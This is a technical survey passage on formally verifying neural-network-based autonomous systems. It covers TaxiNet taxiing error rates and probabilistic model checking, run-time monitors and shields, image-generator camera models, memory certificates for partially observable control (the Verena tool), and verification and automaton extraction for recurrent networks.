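Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and calculate how often this leads to an accident. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and 35 degrees of its direction. They divide the distance into five bands and the heading into three, then replace the camera and TaxiNet with a table of measured error rates. For the heading, 11,108 images gave these rates:

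| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet identified the aircraft's distance band correctly in 62 percent of images. It confused the left side of the line with the right in only eight images.

The table turns the closed loop into a Markov chain, a system in which the current state fixes the probability of each next state. The model checker PRISM can then compute the probability of an accident in under a second, however large the network is. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead should keep going straight, but it does so only 61 percent of the time. It turns right 27 percent of the time and left 12 percent. If the network misreads the heading as left after a right turn, the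 program may command another right turn, which takes the aircraft past 35 degrees.

Under the published rates and rules, the aircraft has about an 8 percent chance of leaving the taxiway within ten steps and about a 10 percent chance of turning too far in that time. Neither would happen if the estimates were perfect.

By the same calculation, a run-time guard lowers both ten-step probabilities to just under 5 percent. The guard uses conditions on TaxiNet's neurons, found with the method of Gopinath and colleagues, to recognise images that the network is likely to misread. It rejected 18 percent of the images. After each rejection the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. In the model, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million, but this assumes that each image is independent of the others. Images taken moments apart share the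 same glare or shadow, so the guard would often reject several in a row.

The calculation is exact for the given error rates, but those rates are estimated from a sample. For instance, the table lists a rate of zero for an error that never occurred in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the accident probabilities, but the tool could finish within two hours only for runs of a few steps. Both analyses assume that the images are independent draws from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

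### The weakest condition on the estimates

A guarantee without probabilities requires a condition that every estimate must satisfy. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues compute this condition automatically from the steering program and a model of the aircraft's motion. They leave out the network and assume that any estimate may occur at any time. Their algorithm works backwards from the accidents, finds the estimates that would make one unavoidable, and forbids only those. The result is the weakest condition that guarantees the modelled aircraft's safety, so any network that violates it can cause an accident.

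The smallest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings. If the aircraft is on the right and points right, it must turn left. The program turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". Only the last is correct, but the other two are harmless because they lead to the same turn. When engineers train or test a network on images with known positions, they can require its estimates to be among the acceptable ones.

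During operation the true position is unknown, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute a condition on the sequence of estimates alone. The condition is expressed as a monitor, a small state machine that updates with each estimate and stops the aircraft if it receives a forbidden estimate. The smallest model has 99 states, and its monitor has seven. The model with 101 positions has 92,709 states, and its monitor has 301. Computing that monitor took 82 seconds.

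The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach without an accident. Each estimate determines a command, and each command determines how the aircraft moves. A known starting point and the sequence of estimates therefore determine the true position, even if every estimate is wrong. The monitor works like a history variable that stores the hidden position.

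This depends on a known start and motion without disturbances. Under those assumptions, the monitor could calculate the aircraft's position from past commands and steer it without a camera. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind would make that calculation wrong. A monitor that allowed for gusts would have to forbid more estimates, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note that for some systems no condition on the estimates alone is enough.

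PRISM confirmed that the monitored model never has an accident, but this doesn't measure how often TaxiNet satisfies the condition. The probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of TaxiNet. With the error rates in the published code, the monitor stops the aircraft within two steps in about 8 percent of runs.

### When the light changes

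An average error rate can hide conditions in which the network fails badly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) split a set of TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network read the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones. Of the dark images taken when the aircraft was on the centre line and pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet read 499 correctly but read 621 as showing that the aircraft pointed left.

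They then computed the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far within 40 steps, if it starts on the centre line and points straight with a probability of at least 90 percent:

| Lighting | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Error rates from all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

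Nobody knows in advance when clouds will arrive, so Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for any order of conditions. They look for a property of the aircraft's likely positions that every stretch of driving, bright or dark, preserves while adding a risk of at most ε. This is an inductive invariant over probabilities instead of states. After k stretches, the risk is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The bound covers only the listed conditions, each of which needs its own set of images, so a proof built from bright and dark images does not cover fog.

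*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) weakens its safety guarantee when its model of perception is probably invalid in a new environment.

Other recent methods intervene while the system runs. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) replace each measured error rate with a confidence interval. Before every action, a program called a shield compensates for poor sensing by using all the estimates and actions so far to work out how likely each true state is. Since the error rates are uncertain, it computes a range for each likelihood. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability β, even for the worst values in those ranges.

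For TaxiNet, their theorem guarantees that the aircraft stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least β^H. With β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability falls to 36 percent after 20 steps, although the real system may do much better. The theorem also requires the true error rates to lie within the intervals, and a change in the light can push them outside. An older type of shield records only which estimates are possible in each state, not how likely they are. It found no safe strategy for TaxiNet, so the probabilities are essential here.

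*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) instead changes the estimate before it reaches the steering program. The method starts from a perception contract, a relation between true states and estimates much like the circles in the 2021 method. Correctness requires that any estimate the contract allows preserves the invariant, and conformance requires that the real network produces only such estimates. For a given estimate, the contract also gives all the true states that could lie behind it. The corrected system acts as if the most dangerous of these were true, for example the one with the shortest gap to the car ahead.

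Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars that follow another vehicle in varied weather, including rain and fog. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system was unsafe, the correction made 33 safe, and corrected trips took only 2.8 percent longer on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to a lack of conformance, meaning that the backward relation they had learned from data sometimes left out the true state.

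### Image generators as camera models

A second neural network that draws the picture for a given position can also replace the missing camera formula. Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing problem with images from the flight simulator X-Plane. Besides position and heading, their generator takes two inputs that account for differences between pictures from the same position. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with these same inputs, so ordinary network solvers can analyse it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a joined network of this kind among its benchmarks.

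In this approach, a proof covers every picture the generator can produce. The extra inputs in the taxiing generator have no direct physical meaning, so it is unclear which real conditions a range of values represents. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace them with measurable quantities that describe conditions such as the lighting. Their generators have only about 30,000 to 230,000 parameters, but they reproduced unseen pictures more faithfully than older generators with up to 130 times as many.

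The main test was a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The network estimates the distance from a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and the controller also receives the true speed. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances, up to 60 metres, and speeds, up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells:

| Camera model | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
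| Older greyscale generator, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Older greyscale generator, new verifier | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour generator, new verifier | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new verifier had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells. The car can slow by at most 7.93 metres per second squared, so even full braking comes too late from nearly a third of all starting combinations. Most of the unsafe cells are therefore not caused by a fault in the network.

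More accurate perception can also make a proof harder. A larger perception network that uses attention, as many modern vision systems do, had less than half the distance error of a small conventional one. But in ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with the larger network and 120 with the smaller one.

All of these proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated images, and they state that there is no formal guarantee that a generator matches the camera it replaces. If real fog results in a camera image that the generator cannot produce, the proof does not cover it.

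In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) model uncertainty in what the camera sees as geometric changes to the image, instead of learning a generator. They construct a mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound. This gives guaranteed bounds on the states the system can reach, provided real images vary only in the ways the transformations describe. Shifting or rotating an image can represent a small change in the camera's position, but it can't represent changes in appearance such as a wet runway or the light at dusk.

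## A robot that reads its altitude once

A camera gives a controller a new estimate of its position at every step, even if some are wrong. In *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, Pan, Wang and colleagues describe a robot that gets information about its altitude only once and has to rely on that information until it reaches a wall.

The robot moves from left to right, one unit per step, and at each step it can also move up or down by at most 1. It starts at x = 0 with an altitude y between 0 and 6. A wall at x = 7 has two doors, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. Hitting the wall anywhere else is unsafe. The robot always observes x, but it learns about y only at x = 1, where a beacon reports z = y + b. The hidden bias b is either +1 or −1 and stays the same throughout the run, so a reading of 1.5 could mean an altitude of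 0.5 or 2.5.

The robot can get through a door without finding out whether its reading is 1 too high or 1 too low. It stores the reading as w and adds each later move u to w, where u is negative for a descent. It steers w towards 1.5 as fast as it can. If w is 1.5 at the wall, the altitude is 0.5 or 2.5, and there is a door at each. For example, if the reading is 5, the altitude is 4 or 6. The robot moves down by 1 three times and then by 0.5, which brings w to 1.5. The highest possible reading, 7, requires a descent of 5.5, which takes all six moves the robot has left after the beacon.

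No rule that uses only the current observation can do this. At positions 2 to 6 the rule's only input is x, so its five moves there are the same in every run. Let C be their total. Only the move at the beacon can depend on the reading, and it changes the altitude by at most 1. If a reading z fits both biases, z plus the beacon move plus C must lie between 1 and 2, so z + C must lie between 0 and 3. But the readings that fit both biases cover a range 4 units wide (from 1 to 5 if the first move is level), and adding the same C to each doesn't narrow that range, so some of them must break this condition.

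### What the stored number means

From the beacon onwards, every run satisfies the condition

y = w − 1 or y = w + 1

The relation between y and w holds once the robot reads the beacon, and each move preserves it by adding the same u to both. So if w is between 1 and 2 when the robot reaches the wall, the robot is in one of the doors.

The weaker condition w − 1 ≤ y ≤ w + 1 is also true in every run, but it doesn't prove safety. With w = 1.5, it allows an altitude of 1.5, where the robot would hit the wall between the doors. No other value of w helps, because the condition allows a range 2 units wide and each door is only 1 unit wide. The proof fails because the condition allows altitudes that the robot cannot have.

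The variable w has to exist in the running controller, unlike history variables that people add only for a proof. The proof must therefore cover both the controller's memory and what that memory implies about the hidden state.

### The epistemic certificate

Pan and colleagues call such a proof an epistemic certificate, because it concerns what the controller can know. Their controllers start with a memory value m₀, choose the action π(m) when the memory is m, and replace m with upd(m, o) after a new observation o. The memory always includes the latest observation. A certificate consists of two conditions, here named Fits and Win. Fits(m, s) relates each memory value m to the plant states s that may be the true one. Win(m) picks out the memory values from which the controller can stay safe forever. They must meet three requirements:

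1. *Start.* Win(m₀) holds, and Fits(m₀, s) holds for every initial state s.
2. *Safety.* If Win(m) and Fits(m, s) hold, then s is not unsafe.
3. *Step.* Suppose Win(m) and Fits(m, s) hold, and the action π(m) can take the plant from s to s′ with observation o. Then Win(m′) and Fits(m′, s′) hold for the new memory m′ = upd(m, o).

We can prove that a certificate guarantees safety by induction on the steps of any run, with plant states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and memory values m₀, m₁, m₂, …. By the first requirement, Win(m₀) and Fits(m₀, s₀) hold. If Win(mᵢ) and Fits(mᵢ, sᵢ) hold, then by the third requirement both also hold for i + 1. So both hold at every step, and by the second requirement no state in the run is unsafe.

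For the robot, Fits says that y is between 0 and 6 before the beacon, and w − 1 or w + 1 from the beacon onwards. Between the beacon and the wall, Win is the condition

x − 6 < w < 9 − x

At x = 7 this requires w to be between 1 and 2. One step earlier the allowed range is 0 to 3, because one move can correct w by up to 1. Each further step back widens the range by 1 on both sides. At the beacon the range is −5 to 8, which includes every possible reading.

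"Win(m) and Fits(m, s)" is an inductive invariant over memory and plant state. Conversely, any such invariant that proves safety gives a certificate if we use the invariant as Fits and count every memory value as winning. Certificates therefore can't prove anything that ordinary invariants can't. Their advantage is that a tool can look for Fits first and work out the actions afterwards.

### Finding the memory from short runs

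The tool that Pan and colleagues built, Verena, takes a formal model of the plant and treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses actions, the environment chooses everything that the model leaves open, and the controller wins if no run reaches an unsafe state. Verena works as follows:

1. Consider all histories of up to h actions and observations. For each, compute the set of plant states that are still possible.
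2. Check whether the controller can stay safe for h steps. If it can't, no winning controller exists, and Verena reports this.
3. Look for sets whose formulas differ only in their numerals, and replace those numerals with memory variables. The result is Fits.
4. Solve a game over memory values. If the controller wins, return its actions and memory updates. Otherwise increase h and start again.

In step 3, one history of the robot leaves the altitudes 1.5 − 1 and 1.5 + 1, and another leaves 2.5 − 1 and 2.5 + 1. Replacing 1.5 and 2.5 with w gives the condition that proves safety. A similar replacement would have helped with the program that counts x and y up and down, by turning "x = 1 and y = 1" into "x = k and y = k", which means x = y. Verena tries replacements with few variables first. If one pattern can't cover all the sets, it uses several patterns and adds a variable that records which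 one applies.

In each round of the game in step 4, the controller chooses an action, the environment chooses a possible observation, and the controller chooses its next memory value. That value must fit every plant state that could have resulted. The hidden state is no longer part of the game, so both players see everything. Verena starts with the memory values that fit only safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the controller can't force the next value to stay in the set, until there are none left to remove. The remaining values make up Win.

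Verena may run forever, because the general problem is undecidable for infinitely many states, even when the controller observes everything. This can happen when the game is unwinnable but the controller can survive any fixed number of steps, or when a winning controller exists but the patterns from short runs are never precise enough to prove it safe.

### Tests and ablations

Pan and colleagues tested Verena on 30 problems with real-valued states and actions, 10 of which have no winning controller. It solved 29, either by producing a controller or by proving that none exists. Solving them took a median of 15.6 seconds and a maximum of 218. It failed only on a congestion-control problem, where the solver got stuck eliminating quantifiers in the game over memory values.

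Besides the current observation, the memories had a median of two variables and never more than seven. Verena found them from runs of at most six steps. The rule for updating the memory was usually more complicated than the policy, with a median of 16 cases compared with six. No standard set of such problems existed, so Pan and colleagues made their own by generalising earlier models. The success rate is therefore only limited evidence about other kinds of problems.

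They also removed parts of the method one at a time and ran each reduced version on 45 problems, the original 30 and 15 with a finite choice of actions:

| Problems | Number | No winning controller exists | Full method | Game skipped | Last two or three observations | No learned meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Robot navigation | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
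| Lander descent | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Congestion control | 10 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Finite actions | 15 | – | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | – | 44 | 15 | 27 | 6 |

In the last column, Fits is true exactly when the plant is in a safe state, whatever the memory contains. The version that skips the game keeps the learned Fits but counts as winning every memory value that fits some state.

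A memory of the last two or three observations did well on the problems with finite actions. In robot navigation, lander descent and congestion control, however, the number of problems it solved equals the number that have no winning controller. Verena can refute problems with no winning controller in step 2, without using the memory, so the short memory probably produced no winning controller in these three families. Storing only the latest observation solved 22 problems in total.

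A short memory can be enough if the controller uses the information before losing it. The two-door robot could use the beacon reading z for only two moves. If the first move is level and z is between 1 and 5, two moves that add up to 3 − z bring the altitude to 2 or 4. If z is below 1 or above 5, the robot can infer the bias, because the other bias would put it outside its possible range. Two moves are again enough to reach altitude 2 or 4. The robot can then forget the reading and descend by 1.5 in total, to 0.5 or 2.5.

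### Feedback that arrives late

Two of the congestion-control problems show that a small change in what the controller observes can change what it must remember. A sender chooses a rate on a link whose bandwidth is fixed but hidden. The link loses packets if the rate equals or exceeds the bandwidth. The sender must never exceed the bandwidth by more than 1, and must keep trying higher rates until it reaches the bandwidth.

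If the sender learns of losses immediately, it needs to track only a lower bound a and an upper bound b on the bandwidth. It sends at a + 1. If no packets are lost, it raises a by 1. If packets are lost, the bandwidth is between a and a + 1, and the sender can safely stay at a + 1. For example, with a bandwidth of 2.5, it might send at 2, then at 3, and then stay at 3.

In the second problem, loss reports reach the sender one round late. After the sender tries a rate of 2, it can't yet determine whether 2 is a lower or an upper bound. If it went straight on to 3 and the bandwidth was 1.5, it would exceed the limit, so Verena's controller sends at 2 again while it waits. The controller stores a lower bound, a second rate, and a flag that shows whether the second rate is a confirmed upper bound or still has no result.

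Aurora's window of recent measurements does not store such bounds. Earlier work on provable congestion control used them, but people had to supply the sets of possible states, the invariants and a template for the controller.

### Tracking every possible state

In the classical solution, which John Reif published in 1984, the controller remembers the set of states that are still possible. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) gives the update rule. After each action, the controller takes every state that the action can lead to from the current set and keeps those that match the new observation. If the robot reads 5, its altitude could be 4 or 6, and after it moves down by 1, its altitude could be 3 or 5.

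This memory contains everything the controller can infer from its history, but the number of possible sets may be huge. A plant with 20 states has about a million nonempty sets of states. Deciding whether a controller can reach a target takes polynomial time if the controller observes everything, but exponential time in the worst case if it doesn't. Random choices don't help with safety, because if a randomised controller can avoid the unsafe states with probability 1, a deterministic one can avoid them with certainty.

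Chatterjee and colleagues reduce the number of sets an algorithm has to store. A controller that can stay safe when any state in K is possible can also stay safe when only some of those states are, by acting the same way. The algorithm therefore needs to store only the largest sets for which the controller can stay safe. That still doesn't make the construction practical for most infinite systems. The two-door robot has infinitely many sets, one for each value of w, but they all have the same form, which Verena's single variable captures.

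### Predicates over what the controller can see

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner (2008), in *Abstraction Refinement for Games with Incomplete Information*, made the construction finite with predicate abstraction. They first grouped the plant's states by predicates, then tracked sets of groups instead of sets of states. With k predicates, there can still be as many as 2^(2^k) such sets.

Partial observation adds a cause of false alarms. The abstract controller may have less information than the real one, so it may have to treat two situations alike that the real controller can tell apart. With a predicate such as "the hidden altitude is below the observed reading", the real controller has the reading, but the abstract controller has neither the reading nor the predicate's truth value. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner therefore avoid predicates that mix observable and hidden variables.

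Even then, the abstraction may need a predicate about a variable that has nothing to do with danger. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden value is 0 or 1, and the controller must output the same value. An observable number always keeps its sign if the hidden value is 0 and changes sign if it is 1. The controller can choose the right output by watching the sign, so the abstraction needs the predicate "the number is positive", although neither sign is unsafe.

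Craig interpolation can find such predicates. An abstract counterexample is a plan for the environment that covers every sequence of actions the controller might try. For each sequence, Dimitrova and Finkbeiner write a formula describing a run that ends badly. Two runs must have the same readings until the controller's actions differ, but their hidden values may differ from the start, so the formulas share only observable variables. If each formula has a solution but together they have none, the controller could have told the runs apart, and an interpolant gives a condition on the readings that distinguishes them. They adapted the interpolation procedure so that each inequality refers to a single moment, because a predicate has to describe one state.

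To make refinement terminate for some infinite systems, they use Jhala and McMillan's method of limiting the numerals and raising the limit when necessary. Refinement then terminates if the states can be divided into a suitable finite set of groups, as they can for some systems with clocks. *Counterexample-guided Synthesis of Observation Predicates*, by Dimitrova and Finkbeiner, extends the approach to real-time controllers and refines the set of observations that the controller tracks.

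The 2008 method requires a finite set of actions and lists them one by one. Pan and colleagues compared SPIAR, which implements this method, with Verena on three kinds of problem while increasing the number of actions. SPIAR exceeded the five-minute limit on the larger robot and part-sorting problems, and took about 30 seconds on the largest problem of the third kind, in which two processes share a resource. Verena represents actions by formulas, and its running time rose only modestly.

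### Adding a sensor instead

If no controller can win with the available observations, the remaining option is to observe more. *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu, 2014) uses the refinement method to find out which observations to add. When the method shows that a task is impossible, it is run again with every variable observable. If the task is still impossible, better sensing can't help. If it becomes possible, the predicates in the new proof show which variables the controller needs to observe and how precisely.

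In Fu and colleagues' main example, a robot must avoid walls and two moving obstacles, but it receives its exact vertical position only at every other step. Each vertical move covers between 1 and 1.5 units. They gave the robot two extra variables, a lower and an upper bound on its position. With these, their method found a winning controller, so the robot needed no new sensor. The method took 5.8 minutes and used 45 predicates and 2,516 abstract states. The numbers in the predicates had at most one decimal place, so a sensor accurate to one decimal place would be enough. No predicate mentioned the upper bound, so the robot didn't need to store it. When the robot also couldn't see the obstacle in the other half of the space, the method took about 30 minutes and needed 60 predicates.

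A more accurate sensor doesn't always replace memory. Suppose the beacon in the two-door example reported the exact altitude. A robot without memory could still use that reading to choose only one move, and its later moves would add up to a fixed total. This can bring the robot to a door from every possible altitude only if those altitudes span less than 5 units, but they span 6. To do without memory, the robot would need to read its altitude after the beacon too.

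### What a trained controller would require

Verena synthesizes each controller from a formal model of the plant and writes its policy and memory update as lists of cases. It uses no neural network or training data, and the same construction produces both the controller and its certificate.

The certificate would also apply to a trained controller. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) describes such a controller as a function that takes an observation and a hidden state (the network's memory) and returns an action and a new hidden state. This function would replace π and upd. Someone would still have to supply a model of the plant, find suitable conditions Fits and Win, and prove the three requirements, with the step requirement now covering the whole network.

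Finding Fits is likely to be the hardest part, because nobody chose what the numbers in a trained memory mean. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that computing exactly which memory values can occur in a given situation is infeasible for any nontrivial network of this kind. Formal methods typically use a separate interval for each number in the memory instead. This would fail for the two-door robot. At altitude y, the stored value can be only y − 1 or y + 1, but an interval containing both would also include everything in between, which is the weaker condition that couldn't prove safety. A certificate doesn't need the exact set of possible values, but it does need to distinguish these two cases.

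A trained memory would also be inexact. Suppose a network stored the beacon reading correctly and steered as the robot does, but each update of w added an error of up to δ. Five updates occur between the reading and the last move, so the altitude at the wall could be off by 5δ. The robot aims for the middle of a door and has 0.5 to spare on each side, so δ would have to be below 0.1. Fits would have to include this growing error. On a run of unlimited length, the error could grow without bound unless new readings corrected it.

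One way around the problem is to decide in advance what the memory should represent. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses it to hold an estimate of the plant's state, training the controller together with a second network that computes this estimate from the plant's outputs. The paper certifies stability with a Lyapunov function, whose value falls as the system approaches its target. A single estimate with an error margin would not be enough for the two-door robot, though, because an estimate of w with a margin of 1 is the same interval again.

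A designer can also leave the trained memory unverified and restrict the controller's actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), a shield tracks the set of possible states and allows only actions that are safe for all of them. This guarantee doesn't depend on the network's memory, but it again requires the computation needed to track sets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of observations that several states share, and uses smaller shields for parts of the task to limit this growth. According to Marzari and colleagues, demonstrations of shields that guarantee safety at run time have mostly involved small problems with discrete states.

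## Recurrent networks

A recurrent network is a neural network that carries numbers from one step to the next. Unlike the number that the two-door robot stores, these have no meaning that anyone chose in advance. With ReLU neurons, the simplest version is

hₜ = ReLU(W·hₜ₋₁ + V·xₜ + b), aₜ = g(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the memory after step t, a list of numbers, all initially zero. The reading is xₜ, the action is aₜ, and g is the network's remaining layers. Training sets W, V, b and g, which then stay fixed.

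*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses a toy network with one memory neuron, hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ). Suppose a controller brakes whenever this neuron is at least 1. The readings 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the memory values 0.5, 2, 1 and 0, so the controller brakes when it reads −1 at the third step. If −1 had been the first reading, the memory would have been 0 and the controller would not have braked.

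A proof that uses only the current reading must allow for both actions. The full list of readings would determine which action the controller takes, but that list grows at every step.

### One copy of the network per step

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) removes the memory by unrolling the network. After three readings, the toy neuron holds ReLU(ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + x₂) + x₃). A network with three inputs and no memory can compute this, and existing solvers can analyse that network.

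The test case was a pendulum that a network with 16 memory neurons had to keep upright by pushing left or right. The question was whether the pendulum, starting upright or slightly to the right, could lean more than π/70 (about 0.045) radians to the left after a given number of steps. In one failure, the pendulum started upright and motionless, and the network pushed it left three times in a row, leaving it 0.046 radians to the left.

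The encoding builds a new unrolling for every action, with one copy of the recurrent layer for the first action, two for the second and so on, so eight steps need 36 copies. The more efficient of two encodings used 273 variables for one step and 4,970 for eight, and none of its checks took longer than 32 seconds. The slowest check with the other encoding took 693 seconds.

Hosseini and Lomuscio, in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, introduced a more efficient encoding. It keeps the memory after each step as a set of variables and reuses them at the next, so each step adds only one copy. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* adds a quick calculation of each neuron's range, which often settles whether the neuron is on or off before the exact solver starts. The paper compares all three methods on a simulated lunar lander whose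 network has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. These are the times in seconds for checking that the lander's tilt stays below π/30 after a given number of steps:

| Steps | New unrolling for each action | Memory carried over | Memory carried over, ranges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 93 | 73 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

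All three methods become slower as the number of steps grows, and none of these checks covers what happens after the last step.

### Bounding the memory

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by finding an invariant for the memory. Suppose every reading of the toy network lies between −3 and 3, and the task is to prove that the neuron stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that before step t, the memory is at most 3(t − 1). This holds before the first step, when the memory is 0. If it holds before step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds before step t + 1. The neuron therefore never exceeds 15 during the five steps.

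To check this, the solver needs only one copy of the network, with the old memory value and the step number t as extra inputs. The step number is a history variable because the network doesn't count steps.

The tool finds the slope, here 3, by trial and error. If the bound is too tight, the solver finds a step that breaks it, and if it is too loose, the invariant holds but doesn't prove the property. Neurons in the same layer affect one another, and loosening one bound can invalidate another, so the tool uses an optimiser to choose all the bounds together.

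The tests used networks that recognise a speaker from a voice sample. On a small network, the tool answered a query about 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. The main experiment covered six networks of about 220 neurons, with two to eight memory neurons in each recurrent layer, and sequences of 2 to 20 steps. For each query, the tool tried to prove that changing each input by at most 0.01 could not make the network rank its second-choice speaker above its first. It succeeded on 1,919 of 2,850 queries and left the rest unresolved. On the network with eight memory neurons in one layer, it succeeded for all 25 voice inputs at 2 steps, but for only five at 3 steps and two at each length from 4 to 20 steps.

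Jacoby and colleagues explain that the bounds keep growing with time, although the neurons' values usually don't. For example, the neuron hₜ = ReLU(0.5·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) keeps half its value at each step. If the readings are again at most 3, its value never exceeds 6, because 0.5·6 + 3 = 6. A bound proportional to t − 1 must be at least 3 after the first step, so it is at least 57 just before step 20. The constant bound of 6 is tighter and holds for unlimited time.

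These tests involve no plant, so each reading can take any value in its range, regardless of the network's earlier outputs. A closed-loop proof may also need a condition that links the memory to the plant's state, like the certificate for the two-door robot.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Computing bounds on memory neurons requires the network's weights. Another approach uses the network's behaviour to build a small imitation of it, then checks the imitation instead. The imitation is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of symbols, changes state after each one, and then accepts or rejects the sequence.

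In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the target on every sequence and, if it doesn't, returns a sequence on which they differ. L* treats two sequences as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that the target accepts after one but not the other. If the target is a finite automaton, L* eventually finds the smallest automaton that matches it.

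Running the network answers a membership query. Nobody can run it on every possible sequence, so equivalence queries need a substitute. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, divide the network's possible memory values into regions to build a second, rough automaton, which they compare with the one L* proposes. When the two automata differ on a sequence, the method runs the network on it to find out which is wrong, then corrects the proposal or splits a region. This comparison uses the memory values, although L*'s proposals depend only on inputs and outputs.

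Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, each defined by an automaton with 5 or 10 states. The method recovered exactly the intended language for 36 of the networks, within 30 seconds each. For one other network, trained on a five-state language, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, because the two automata it compared agreed with each other but not with the network.

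Some networks are not equivalent to any finite automaton. To recognise balanced parentheses, for example, a network must count how many are open, and that count has no limit. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample raised the depth by one. The refinement that added x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3 in turn failed to finish for a similar reason. After 400 seconds, the automaton for one network had reached depth 8. The search had also found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, even though the network had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training examples correctly.

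A network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. The method found within seconds that the network wrongly accepts "25.net". The method never produced a good automaton for this network, and the last one it proposed, with 134 states, did little better than chance on the training examples.

### What the queries guarantee

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use only inputs and outputs, and let the property guide the search:

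1. L* proposes an automaton, and a model checker looks for a forbidden sequence that it accepts.
2. If there is one, the network is run on it. If the network accepts it too, the error is real. Otherwise L* uses the sequence to improve its proposal.
3. If there is none, the tool draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. L* learns from any such sequence. If none turns up, the tool reports that the property holds.

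The evaluation covered 30 networks and 138 specifications. Checking the learned automata took 21 seconds on average, compared with 92 for random testing alone, and the errors it found were about 11 symbols long, compared with 111 for random testing. For 81 of the 109 errors it found, repeating a loop in the automaton produced many more, which suggests a systematic fault. But random testing found errors for 122 specifications, so checking the automata missed at least 13 real violations.

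Any error the method reports is certain, because the network actually made it. A report that the property holds is statistical. At the settings in these tests, it gives 99.95 percent confidence that a random sequence has less than a 0.05 percent chance of violating the property.

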